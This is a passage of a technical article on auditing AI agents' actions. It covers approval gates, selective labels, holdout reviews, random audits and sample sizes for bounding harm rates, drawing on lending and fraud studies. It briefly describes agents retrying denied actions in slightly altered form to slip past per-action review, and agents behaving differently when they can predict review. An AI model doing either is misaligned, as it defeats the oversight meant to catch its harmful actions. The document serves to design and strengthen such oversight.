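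One month of data isn't enough for this, because the lenient reviewer's 17 could easily be 8 higher or lower by chance. The result in the example also depends mostly on the lenient reviewer's records, since fewer denials leave fewer outcomes unknown.

Contraction, the method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, relies on the lenient reviewer in the same way. Suppose the company wants to know how a classifier that approves 99% of actions compares with the moderate reviewer, who also approves 99%. It takes the following steps:

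1. Start with the lenient reviewer's 5,000 actions, of which 4,980 ran and have known outcomes.
2. Rank those 4,980 by the classifier's risk score and remove the 30 riskiest. With the 20 that the reviewer denied, that makes 50 denials, or 1%.
3. Count the harm that remains. If 9 of the 30 removed actions did harm, 8 harmful ones are left, or 0.16% of the 5,000.

The moderate reviewer let through 0.26%, so the classifier does better at the same approval rate. The comparison counts the 20 actions the lenient reviewer denied as ones the classifier would also deny, so it is less accurate if the two often disagree.

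Contraction can only remove approvals, so it can't assess a rule more lenient than the most lenient reviewer, whose approval rate here is 99.6%. Automating region B means approving 100%, so the company can use contraction to choose a classifier for B but not to estimate what would happen with no check at all.

An analyst might instead extend the trend across reviewers, but in this example that would underestimate the harm. From the strict reviewer to the lenient one, the approval rate rises from 98% to 99.6% and harm rises from 0.10% to 0.34%. A straight line through these points gives 0.40% at full approval, or 20 harmful actions in 5,000, but the true figure is 25. The estimate is too low because 8 of the 20 actions the lenient reviewer denied were harmful, not 3 as the line predicts. This kind of error is likely because the actions that even a lenient person refuses tend to be the worst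 ones.

The best evidence would come from a reviewer who approves everything, because no outcomes would be missing, even though the reviewer's verdicts would be worthless. If the company gave this reviewer 3,000 random actions from B and investigated them all, it would expect to find about 15 harmful ones. That would put the harm rate at 0.5%, give or take about 0.25 percentage points.

Random assignment is realistic only if the company has a central queue of requests. Users of coding agents generally review their own agent's actions, so a user who seems strict may just work on riskier systems. D'Amour's assumption that the outcome depends only on the decision must also hold, and it fails if a strict reviewer also watches approved commands and stops them when they go wrong. Comparing reviewers doesn't help with region A, because no reviewer sees anything there.

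### What agreement between reviewers can add

When reviewers always deny a certain kind of action, it never runs, so there are no outcomes to analyse. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* fills this gap with the reviewers' judgement. Its method first fits a model to predict the human decision. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, the method adds the case to the data with the reviewers' judgement as its outcome. It then applies inverse-probability weighting to the remaining cases, whose probabilities are not close to zero.

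The paper tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. On the real data, the additions made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few reports that staff would almost certainly have dismissed. They helped a lot in a partly simulated version with many such reports. But in that version the staff's confident dismissals were always correct by design, so it couldn't test whether consistent experts are right.

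*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate agreement among experts when only one expert sees each case, as is usual. The method estimates how much each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction, and counts a confident prediction as agreement only if it draws on many experts' decisions rather than those of one or two. A company could use this to find out whether "always approved" for some kind of command reflects 40 developers or a single one who approves everything. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that agreement can also come from shared mistakes or biases, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out.

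The method would add little in region B. Reviewers deny only about 1% of actions there, so few kinds of action are almost always denied. Region A has no reviewer verdicts to compare, and the only expert judgement about it is the decision to automate it.

We can sometimes compare two rules without knowing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives every missing outcome the value that makes the existing rule's decision look right, then checks whether another rule still does better. If it does, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were. This method requires some observed outcomes, both good and bad, for every kind of case, so it can't be used for region A or for kinds of action that have never yet done harm, which probably make up most of what an agent does.

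### Sessions with many steps

So far each action has been a separate case, but agents work in sessions, where each step depends on earlier ones. To predict how a whole session would go under a new policy, inverse-probability weighting multiplies the weights of all its steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the decision at step $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that happened before it. Suppose a gate reviews each action with 50% probability, and a typical session has 20 actions. The chance that a session runs without any review is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. The company would need around a million sessions to see one that ran as it would under full automation, and that session would get a weight of about a million.

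The *effective sample size* measures how badly such weights reduce the useful data:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 999 sessions have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains, for language model training, that small changes in probability at each step are enough to make weights this uneven, because each weight is a product over many steps. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that even a large effective sample size doesn't show whether the old data cover the cases that the new policy will mostly face. The company's 15,000 verdicts in region B all have a weight of 1, so their effective sample size is 15,000, but none of them comes from A.

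Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters for language-model agents. They tried to predict from one agent's logs how well other agents would do on four sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a text-based world. The session weights spanned about 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The score in the table is a rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts the agents in the right order, −1 if it reverses the order and about 0 if it orders them at random.

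| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | −0.61 |
| The same, with weights scaled to add up to 1 | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Outcome modelling | −0.07 |
| Liu and colleagues' simulator | 0.82 |

The weighting methods did this badly even though Liu and colleagues gave them the old agent's exact probabilities, which a company often wouldn't have. Scaling the weights seems to help, but in long sessions a single log still got nearly all the weight. Some of the apparent successes came from computer rounding errors.

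The simulator learns from the logs how the environment responds, and the new agent then acts inside the simulator. It is the only method in the test that ranked agents better than chance in every comparison, but the comparisons were small. Most involved five versions of one agent, which Liu and colleagues made by replacing some share of its actions with random ones. The company also needs to know whether the harm rate is 0.5% or 1%, and it can learn little about that from a correct ranking.

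Long sessions are also hard to simulate, because an error at one step changes everything after it. If a simulator gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets a 50-step session entirely right about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues reduce errors within each step, but they acknowledge that errors can still build up across steps.

Li and colleagues avoid multiplying weights along the session. They compare how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy, $d(s,a)$, with how often it occurs in the data, $q(s,a)$. Their limit on the squared error is proportional to

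$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

divided by the number of sessions. $\Psi$ is 1 if the data match the new policy exactly, and it becomes infinite if they leave out something the new policy does. The same formula shows what thin coverage costs. Region A makes up 84% of the actions in A and B. If only 1% of the checked actions came from A, $\Psi$ would be about 71, so the company would need roughly 71 times as much data for the same guarantee. Li and colleagues use the formula to choose a limited number of extra trials that fill the worst gaps.

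Their method also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. But an agent's behaviour can depend on anything earlier in the session, so an accurate description of its situation would have to include the whole history, and hardly any situation would then occur twice.

When a reviewer denies a harmful action, the session continues from a safe state, so the approval record also doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed and repaired the mistake or built on it. Suppose each harmful action that runs leads on average to 0.2 further harmful actions, and each of those to another 0.2. With region B automatic, the 75 initial mistakes a month would grow to $75/(1-0.2)$, or about 94. Perfect reviewers would have stopped every chain at its first step, so the record would show only the 75.

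### What changes when the gate goes

All of these methods try to predict the results of a new policy if nothing else changes. But removing the gate may itself change the harm rate, so $h_B^{auto}$ can differ from $h_B$. Besides the reasons given earlier, the rate may change because users who no longer have to answer prompts give the agent longer tasks. If the developer trains later versions on sessions without denials, those versions may not learn what people object to.

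*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that a decision-maker who keeps retraining the rule on the accepted cases alone under these conditions can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In the example used for the proof, the rule accepts a tenth of the cases, all of which turn out well. Retraining on those cases pushes the model to one end of its range, although the complete data would have sent it to the other end. This happens even if the population doesn't react to the rule at all, so any reactions are an additional problem.

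The paper proposes stating a range for the probability of each missing outcome and training the model against the worst case within it. The resulting model stays closer to the right one if the ranges are narrow and few outcomes are missing. In a simulated lending market, it did almost as well as a model trained on every outcome. However, somebody has to supply the ranges, and a company that knew the likely harm rate of unreviewed actions would have much less need for the method.

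There is little evidence on how agents and their users respond when review is removed, and lending is a poor guide to it. For region B, we can summarize the response with one number, $k$, the harm rate after automation divided by the rate under review. The record shows 75 harmful actions a month in B, so there would be about 38 if $k$ is 0.5 and 225 if $k$ is 3. At the earlier costs of 1 for a review and 150 for a harmful action that runs, automating B is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 100 a month, so a rise of one third from the recorded 75 would be enough to reverse the decision.

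## How do holdout reviews and random audits restore the missing cases?

The company can't learn from old records how many harmful actions region A contains, or whether region B would get worse without review. To find out, it has to deliberately collect new records. A small share of the actions is enough if the company picks them at random.

In a *holdout review*, a person checks a random share of the actions that would otherwise run automatically, before they run. In a *random audit*, a person carefully examines a random share of the actions after they run. With a review probability of 1%, either design would pick about 800 of the 80,000 monthly actions in region A.

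### How the two designs work

Both designs follow the same steps:

1. The agent proposes an action that the approval gate would let run automatically.
2. Before any person sees the action, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It selects the action if the number is below the review probability.
3. The software logs the action, the review probability and the draw, whether or not it selected the action.
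4. In a holdout review, a selected action waits for a person's verdict. In a random audit, it runs at once, and an auditor gets a copy of the command and its context.
5. The reviewer or auditor records a verdict. The company records the outcome once any harm has had time to show.

The random sample has to be drawn before anyone sees the cases, because people who can see them tend to pick the odd-looking ones. That is a good way to find problems, but nobody can then say how likely each action was to be reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine, but recommends choosing some audits at random so that they can track trends.

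The agent should not pick the cases for random review itself. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) gave agents a policy of sending about 1% or 0.5% of requests to human review at random, and concluded that shared and structured inputs undermine the agents' collective random choices. An ordinary random number generator outside the agent avoids this problem.

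| | Holdout review | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the sample | a reviewer can stop it | has already happened |
| Outcomes | unknown for denied actions | open to investigation for every sampled action |
| Effect on the agent's work | delay | none |

Suppose 0.5% of the actions in region A are harmful, so that a sample of 800 contains about 4. Holdout reviewers who catch 80% of harmful actions would stop about 3 of them, but nobody would see what those 3 would have done. The company could find out by running them in a disposable copy of the system. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, similarly replayed logged actions that its audit had flagged and counted only those that broke a policy in the replay. A copy can't show some effects, such as how a customer would have reacted to an email.

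Holdout review is better than an audit for irreversible actions, because an audit finds mistakes only after the harm is done. *LatentRiskBench* likewise suggests checking actions with external side effects before they run, and lower-risk internal actions afterwards or by sampling. But holding out 1% of actions for review can prevent at most about 1% of the harm. If even one mistake would be unacceptable for some kind of action, the company should review every action of that kind.

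Audits have the advantage of examining actions that ran with nobody watching, as they would under full automation.

A company that uses both designs on separate random samples can also estimate how much harm review prevents. Suppose that in a year it audits 9,600 actions from region A and finds 48 harmful ones. It also holds out 9,600 actions, investigates the ones that reviewers approved, and finds that 10 did harm. The two samples should have contained about the same number of harmful proposals, so review stopped roughly 38 of 48 harmful proposals, or 79%. Using real actions avoids the problem of unrealistic planted cases.

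### Why a known review probability removes the bias

Let $y_i$ be 1 if action $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is not. Let $p_i$ be its review probability, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the draw selects it. The estimated number of harmful actions is

$$\hat H = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,y_i}{p_i}$$

This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which has the same form as the inverse-probability weighting in the previous section. Only $R_i$ is random, and its average value is $p_i$, so

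$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_i]\,y_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i\,y_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The last sum is the true number of harmful actions, so the estimate is right on average, or *unbiased*. If auditing a random 1% of actions in region A finds 4 harmful ones, the estimate for the region is 4/0.01 = 400.

The derivation does not depend on why some actions are harmful or what reviewers know. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical database commands, the estimate from the approval record was about 4 harmful ones instead of 40. If the software picks 100 of these commands at random and someone investigates each before it runs, they will find about 4 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 40 for all 1,000.

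A model's predictions can make the estimate more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) combines them with random human audits in a doubly robust estimator, which stays unbiased even if the model is wrong. The evaluator must fix the audit probabilities in advance and make each draw independently. The paper recommends this method as the default wherever there is a budget for human auditors.

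The method also works when a classifier selects which actions people see. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses it in training, where one model checks another's answers. A judge reviews every answer the checker flags and a random sample of the others, each chosen with a known probability. Because the judged answers are mostly suspicious ones, the method uses the review probabilities to weight them. The random reviews also expose a checker that avoids false alarms by never flagging anything.

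An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one month, since the 4 harmful actions could easily have been 2 or 7. The estimate also reflects any mistakes the auditors make. If auditors skip the sessions hardest to follow, the real review probability for those sessions is zero, even if a higher one is recorded in the log.

### Lenders and payment companies

Lenders have collected this kind of evidence by approving some applicants at random, including some they might normally reject. The equivalent for an agent is to let a random share of the cases in region B run without review, since some of those might normally be stopped too.

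*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of loans approved in the normal way. The random sample was also the company's only way to check estimates of a credit model's accuracy at ranking applicants, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates from normally approved loans were typically off by 0.12, and reweighting those loans didn't help. A method that filled in the missing outcomes using earlier credit scores was off by only 0.01.

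Banasik's *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* describes an earlier data set from a lender that had accepted virtually everyone. In that data, inferring how rejected applicants would have behaved could improve credit models only modestly, and one standard method achieved very little of that improvement.

A lender doesn't have to randomise every decision. Karlan and Zinman (2011), in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, worked with a bank in the Philippines whose software gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100:

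| Score | Applicants | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Below 31 | 166 | 0% |
| 31 to 45 | 1,601 in this band and the next | 60% |
| 46 to 59 | | 85% |
| Above 59 | 391 | 100% |

In the two middle bands, the software approved 1,272 applicants and rejected 329. The bank wrote off 7.4% of the resulting loans. It learned nothing about how the lowest-scoring applicants would have repaid, because they had no chance of approval.

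Some applicants did not get what the draw assigned them. Of the 1,272 approvals, 351 didn't lead to a loan, while 5 rejected applicants got one anyway. Karlan and Zinman still counted each applicant as part of the group the software had assigned. A company should do the same with holdouts that time out or that a user cancels, because dropping them could bring selection bias back.

A lender can also limit the loss from each bad decision by keeping loans small. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at a Nigerian lender that included a random 8% of new applicants (46,937 people). The lender automatically approved half of them regardless of credit score, but could still refuse anyone it suspected of fraud. The maximum first loan was between about $3 and $36.

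Payment companies have the same problem with fraud, since they never learn whether a charge they blocked was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) describes Stripe's approach, which in its simplest version lets through a random 5% of the charges its fraud model would have blocked. Each of these counts as 20 charges when the company measures the model's accuracy or trains a new model. Cardholders can take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge, so the company waits about 60 days for disputes to arrive before it uses the data. A company auditing an agent would need a similar delay for harms that are slow to appear, such as leaked passwords.

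### What to randomise

So far the software has made a separate draw for each action, but it could also draw once for a session, a user or a class of actions. Manapat warns that the analysis requires independent events and that single charges aren't independent, because a fraudster whose card fails will try it again. The solution is to draw once per payment session and either allow or block everything in it.

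Agents may also retry after a denial, for example by proposing a slightly different file deletion. If each action is drawn for review separately at a 1% rate, the new version has a 99% chance of running unreviewed. Drawing whole sessions instead means the reviewer sees the second attempt as well. Separate draws also interrupt more sessions, since 18% of sessions with 20 actions would contain at least one holdout ($1-0.99^{20}$).

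Mistakes also cluster. An agent that misreads a request may make ten bad edits in a row, so 800 audited actions from 40 sessions provide much less information than one each from 800 sessions.

| Unit of the draw | What it can measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Action | harm rate of single proposals | retries escape review |
| Session | how mistakes build up or get repaired | fewer independent cases |
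| User or team | how people change their habits | users differ widely |
| Class of action | effect of automating the whole class | few classes, which are hard to compare |

To learn whether people give agents longer tasks once the prompts are gone, the company has to randomise users or teams rather than individual sessions. A person who still gets prompts in half of their sessions may not change their habits much.

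In a *staggered rollout*, groups switch to automatic approval at different times, in random order. Suppose the company has 12 similar teams and automates region B for 3 of them each month. After two rounds, 6 teams have automatic approval and 6 still have review, with 7,500 actions in each half. If the vendor updates the model that month, both halves get the new version, so the update can't explain a difference between them. A company that automated every team at once could only compare its results with earlier months, and could mistake the update's effects for those of automation.

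Suppose careful investigation finds 38 harmful proposals in the half with review, including those that reviewers denied, and 50 in the automated half. The ratio $k$ from the previous section would then be about 1.3, which is roughly where automating region B stops being worthwhile. However, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 12, so the company should not decide based on one month of data.

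The groups can also affect each other. If teams share code, one team's unreviewed mistake may break another team's work. Reviewers with fewer requests may read the remaining ones more carefully, which would make the reviewed teams look better than they did before the rollout. Once the last team has switched, no comparison group remains, which is a reason to keep a small holdout permanently.

### Comparing reviewers with and without AI advice

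Sometimes the stakes are too high to let any action run without a human decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a company can still learn in these cases by randomising whether the person sees an AI recommendation.

In the running example, the company could show reviewers a classifier's advice for a random half of the proposals in region B and then investigate every approved action.

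| | Proposals | Approved | Approved and harmful | Approved and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 7,500 | 7,450 | 8 | 7,442 |
| With advice | 7,500 | 7,440 | 3 | 7,437 |

Reviewers with advice let through 5 fewer harmful actions. The company can also work out how many more harmless actions they denied, although it never learns the outcome of a denied action. Because proposals were assigned at random, both halves contain the same number of harmless ones, apart from chance. Reviewers with advice approved 5 fewer harmless actions, so they must have wrongly denied 5 more. The company can't tell how many harmless actions either group denied in total, but the difference is enough to compare the two groups.

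The reasoning depends on a *single-blind* assumption that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human decision. In the bail study that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, this would fail if a judge told a defendant about the algorithm's advice and the defendant behaved differently as a result. In the company's case, it would fail if reviewers passed the classifier's warning on to the agent, which then carried out an approved command more cautiously. Decisions also must not depend on the advice given in earlier cases. Reviewers would violate this requirement if they learned from the classifier what to look for and applied it to proposals that came without advice.

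The analysis of the bail study covers 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a random half of these cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on risk scores. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim data as an illustration of the method.

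Neither group in this design lets the AI system decide alone, so the data give only a range for how well it would do on its own. As D'Amour explains, combining the two groups can narrow this range further than using the more permissive group alone. In the bail study, the range was still informative enough to show that always following the algorithm's recommendation would have led to unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge's decisions did.

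### Keeping reviewers blind

Reviewers should not know which cases are holdouts. If they know that an action would normally run automatically, they may assume it is safe and approve it without reading. If they think someone is testing them, they may read it more carefully than usual. Either way, the verdicts no longer show how reviewers treat ordinary requests. The agent should not be able to predict which actions will be reviewed either, since it might behave differently on those.

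In the Philippine lending study, none of the loan officers, their supervisors or the applicants knew that approval was partly random. The software showed the officers only an instruction to approve or reject.

Blinding reviewers is harder with an agent. Once region B is automatic, reviewers normally see only region C, so they can easily tell that a routine command from B is a holdout. The company can leave holdouts unlabelled and keep a larger random share of routine actions under review, but some reviewers will still guess which actions are holdouts.

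Auditors should also judge an action before they learn what anyone else decided about it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) used this approach to check permissions that a language model had assigned. An expert labelled a random 10% of the records (60) without seeing the model's decisions, because reviewers who only accept or reject existing labels tend to be anchored by them. Comparing the two sets of labels exposed mistakes in the human labels too. However, the same expert settled the disagreements, so that step was not blind.

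### Objections

Holdouts bring back some of the interruptions that automation was supposed to remove. If region B becomes automatic and the company reviews 1% of the 95,000 actions in A and B, it has to do 950 reviews a month. The median review time for the most effective prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 33 seconds. At that speed, the reviews take about 9 hours, while automating B saves about 138. A proper investigation takes longer. At ten minutes each, 950 audits would take 158 hours, more than automation saved, so the company would need a lower audit rate or a quicker check.

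Audits don't interrupt anyone, and software can do some of the work. The automated audit in *LatentRiskBench* cost an estimated $0.0028 per action and typically took 0.43 seconds. At that price, checking all 95,000 actions would cost about $270 a month. The company would still need random human audits to measure the software's error rate.

Random decisions can also make the system perform slightly worse. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, a policy that made 8% of its decisions at random scored about 0.5% lower than one that made no random decisions. The simulation did not measure the full effect on the money collected.

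A more serious objection is that the company would knowingly let risky actions through. Reviewing actions that would otherwise run unchecked adds no risk, but a trial of automation in region B does. If a random 5% of B's actions run without review, that is 750 actions a month, about 4 of them harmful. At the earlier costs of 1 unit per review and 150 per harmful action, the company would save 750 units on reviews and lose about 560 to harmful actions, even if its reviewers would have caught every one. But it runs the trial because it doesn't know the harm rate, and if the rate were ten times higher, the loss would be about 5,600.

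Lenders have had mixed results. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* describes an experiment with 787 applicants whom a lender had rejected but considered potentially creditworthy. According to J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, lending to such applicants was profitable, though much less so than ordinary lending. At Monedo, two thirds of the random loans went bad.

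The company can cap the losses. Manapat suggests a fixed monthly budget for the fraud that a payment company lets through on purpose. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits how often a lender approves applicants below its usual cutoff, and how far below. It also considers smaller steps such as micro-loans. An agent's equivalent might be permission to change 10 records instead of 10,000. The evidence from small steps is weaker, because someone who repays a micro-loan may still default on a larger one.

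Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) object in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* that random approval can harm the people it selects, for example by ruining the credit record of someone who can't repay. Random approval also treats identical applicants differently. Unequal treatment matters less when the cases are an agent's commands, but an unreviewed agent can still harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, for example by deleting a customer's records. That is a good reason to begin with actions that affect only the company and that the company can undo.

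Random selection is also slow to find problems in rare kinds of action. In lending, for example, if a group makes up 1% of rejected applicants and the lender approves 1% of rejections at random, only one rejection in 10,000 produces evidence about that group. Random approval still helped in simulations by Chien and colleagues. In one, a credit model that had never approved anyone from a certain group scored 0.67 for ranking accuracy across all applicants. Random approvals raised its score to 0.74, close to the 0.78 of a model that started with representative data. When judged only on the data it had collected, the model without random approvals scored 0.80 and looked like the best of the three.

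## How many audits are needed, and which cases should be audited?

Audits take people's time, so a company has to decide how many to run and which cases to audit. The number depends mostly on how low a harm rate the company wants to demonstrate. About 300 random audits without a harmful case are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and for very rare disasters no practical number is enough.

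### When the audits find nothing

If a share $h$ of actions is harmful, the chance that $n$ independent random audits all come back clean is $(1-h)^n$. With 300 audits and a harm rate of 1%, this is about 5%. A company that gets 300 clean audits can therefore reject any rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, since such a rate would rarely produce that result. In general, the highest rate it can't reject is

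$$h_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Real auditors miss some harm. If they catch a share $s$ of it, each audit finds a harmful action with probability $sh$ instead of $h$. To show that the harm rate is below a limit $h_0$, the company then needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - s\,h_0)}$$

clean audits, rounded up.

| Limit on the harm rate | Clean audits, if auditors catch everything | Clean audits, if auditors catch 80% |
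|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

At ten minutes each, 3,744 audits would take 624 hours. Even that result would allow a lot of harm, since a 0.1% rate in region A means 80 harmful actions a month.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for false alarms in software that detects AI-written text. Under its conditions, the company must fix the number of audits before it sees any results, and the cases must be independent. The 95% is how often the method would give a correct limit over many repeated audits, not the probability that this agent's harm rate is below the limit.

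Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the formula to human approvals. Ten consecutive approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. For ordinary shell commands, they suggest tolerating a failure rate of 5%, which requires 59 consecutive approvals, and any denial resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row. But as with the repeated windows of 50 reviews, even a much worse agent will eventually pass. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that approvals, however many there are, can't measure the failure rate without review, but random audits of automatic actions can.

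Even a reasonably safe agent will often fail a test that requires every audit to be clean. At the earlier costs, automating region B is worthwhile if fewer than 100 of its 15,000 monthly actions (0.67%) are harmful. Showing this takes 448 clean audits. The true rate is 0.5%, so all 448 would be clean only 11% of the time, and the company would usually fail to justify a worthwhile change. A test that tolerates some harmful cases works better, but 0.5% and 0.67% are so close that the company would need about 13,000 audits for an 80% chance of passing, which is nearly every action in B for a month.

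### When the audits find harm

If the audits turn up $x$ harmful cases, the company can calculate an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end, $h_L$, is the harm rate at which $x$ or more harmful cases would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, $h_U$, is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}h_L^k(1-h_L)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}h_U^k(1-h_U)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

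The 4 harmful actions in 800 audits of region A give an interval from 0.14% to 1.3%, or about 110 to 1,020 harmful actions a month. Small samples give much wider intervals. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents did damage when they repeated the same business task. On one task they did damage in 4 of 32 runs, which gives an interval from 3.5% to 29.0%. On several other tasks they did no damage in 8 runs, but the interval still extends to 36.9%.

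A company can also decide in advance how many harmful cases it will tolerate among those it audits. Showing that the harm rate is below 1% takes 299 audits if none of them finds harm, 473 if one does and 628 if two do.

All these formulas assume independent cases, but mistakes within a session tend to cluster. Suppose the company audits $m$ actions from each session, and the outcomes of two actions in the same session have a correlation of $\rho$. Its $n$ audits are then worth only about

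$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If 800 audits come from 40 sessions, with 20 from each, and $\rho$ is 0.3, they are worth about 119. If all of them are clean, the upper limit on the harm rate is 2.5% instead of 0.4%.

The company can't estimate $\rho$ from audits that find no errors, because every outcome is the same. It has to use earlier data or assume the worst case, $\rho = 1$. In the worst case, the 800 audits would count as 40, and the limit would be 7.2%. Auditing one action from each of many sessions avoids the problem but takes longer, because the auditor has to read up on a new session every time.

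### Auditing risky actions more often

It seems wasteful to spend most audits on actions that look harmless. In *stratified* auditing, the company sorts actions into groups, or strata, and audits each group at its own rate. Suppose it uses a risk score to split region B into two groups and does 300 audits:

| Group | Actions | Audited | Harmful cases found | Each audit counts as | Estimated harmful actions |
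|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1,000 | 200 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Low score | 14,000 | 100 | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| Both | 15,000 | 300 | 5 | | 160 |

The raw share of harmful cases, 5 out of 300 or 1.67%, is misleading because two thirds of the audits were in the small high-score group. Weighting each audited case by the inverse of its audit probability, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, gives an estimate of 160 out of 15,000, or 1.07%.

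A single low-score case accounts for 140 of those 160 harmful actions. The estimate would have been 0.13% without that case and 2% with a second one like it. The company would automate region B at 0.13% but not at 1.07%, so its decision depends on whether the auditors happened to draw that one case. The exact interval for the low-score group is 0.03% to 5.4%, or about 4 to 760 harmful actions.

Concentrating audits on high-scoring cases may or may not help, depending on how well the score predicts harm. The table shows the standard error of the estimated harm rate, in percentage points, for 300 audits of region B.

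| Where the 75 harmful actions are | Same audit rate for all | 200 high-score and 100 low-score audits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 high-score, 55 low-score | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 70 high-score, 5 low-score | 0.41 | 0.21 |

If the score is weak, the company gets a worse estimate than if it had ignored the score, though it finds about three times as many harmful actions to learn from. If the score is good, the 300 audits give an estimate as precise as about 1,100 audits at a uniform rate would.

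*Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate by making the number of audits in each group proportional to $N_g\sqrt{h_g(1-h_g)}$, where $N_g$ is the number of actions in the group and $h_g$ is its harm rate. With the weak score, it would put 259 of the 300 audits in the low-score group, and the standard error would be 0.39, barely lower than if the company ignored the score. The company has to guess the harm rates to use the formula, so it should start with a fairly even split and adjust it in later months.

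Every group needs an audit rate above zero. If the company had skipped the low-score group, it would have counted 20 harmful actions and had no data to show that the count was wrong. It would also never find out if a model update led to a new kind of mistake that isn't reflected in the score. A tiny rate is only slightly better, because each harmful case found would then get a very large weight.

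### How Pinterest measures rare violations

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system of this kind that has run daily for over a year at the image-sharing site Pinterest. For each policy, the system estimates *prevalence*, the share of a day's views that went to content violating the policy. Prevalence correlated only weakly with user reports, so companies that judge an agent by its incident reports may misjudge how often it fails.

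The system draws a random sample of content each day, in which the chance of drawing item $j$ is proportional to

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

$C_j$ is the number of views and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Pinterest normally sets $\nu$ and $\gamma$ to 1, so an item with twice the views and three times the score is about six times as likely to be sampled. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every item's chance above zero. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. A company auditing an agent could let $C_j$ be the number of records an action touches.

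A language model then labels each sampled item as violating the policy ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$). If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing the item in draw $i$, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

Dividing by $p_i$ cancels the preference for risky items, so a bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the confidence interval became 63% wider.

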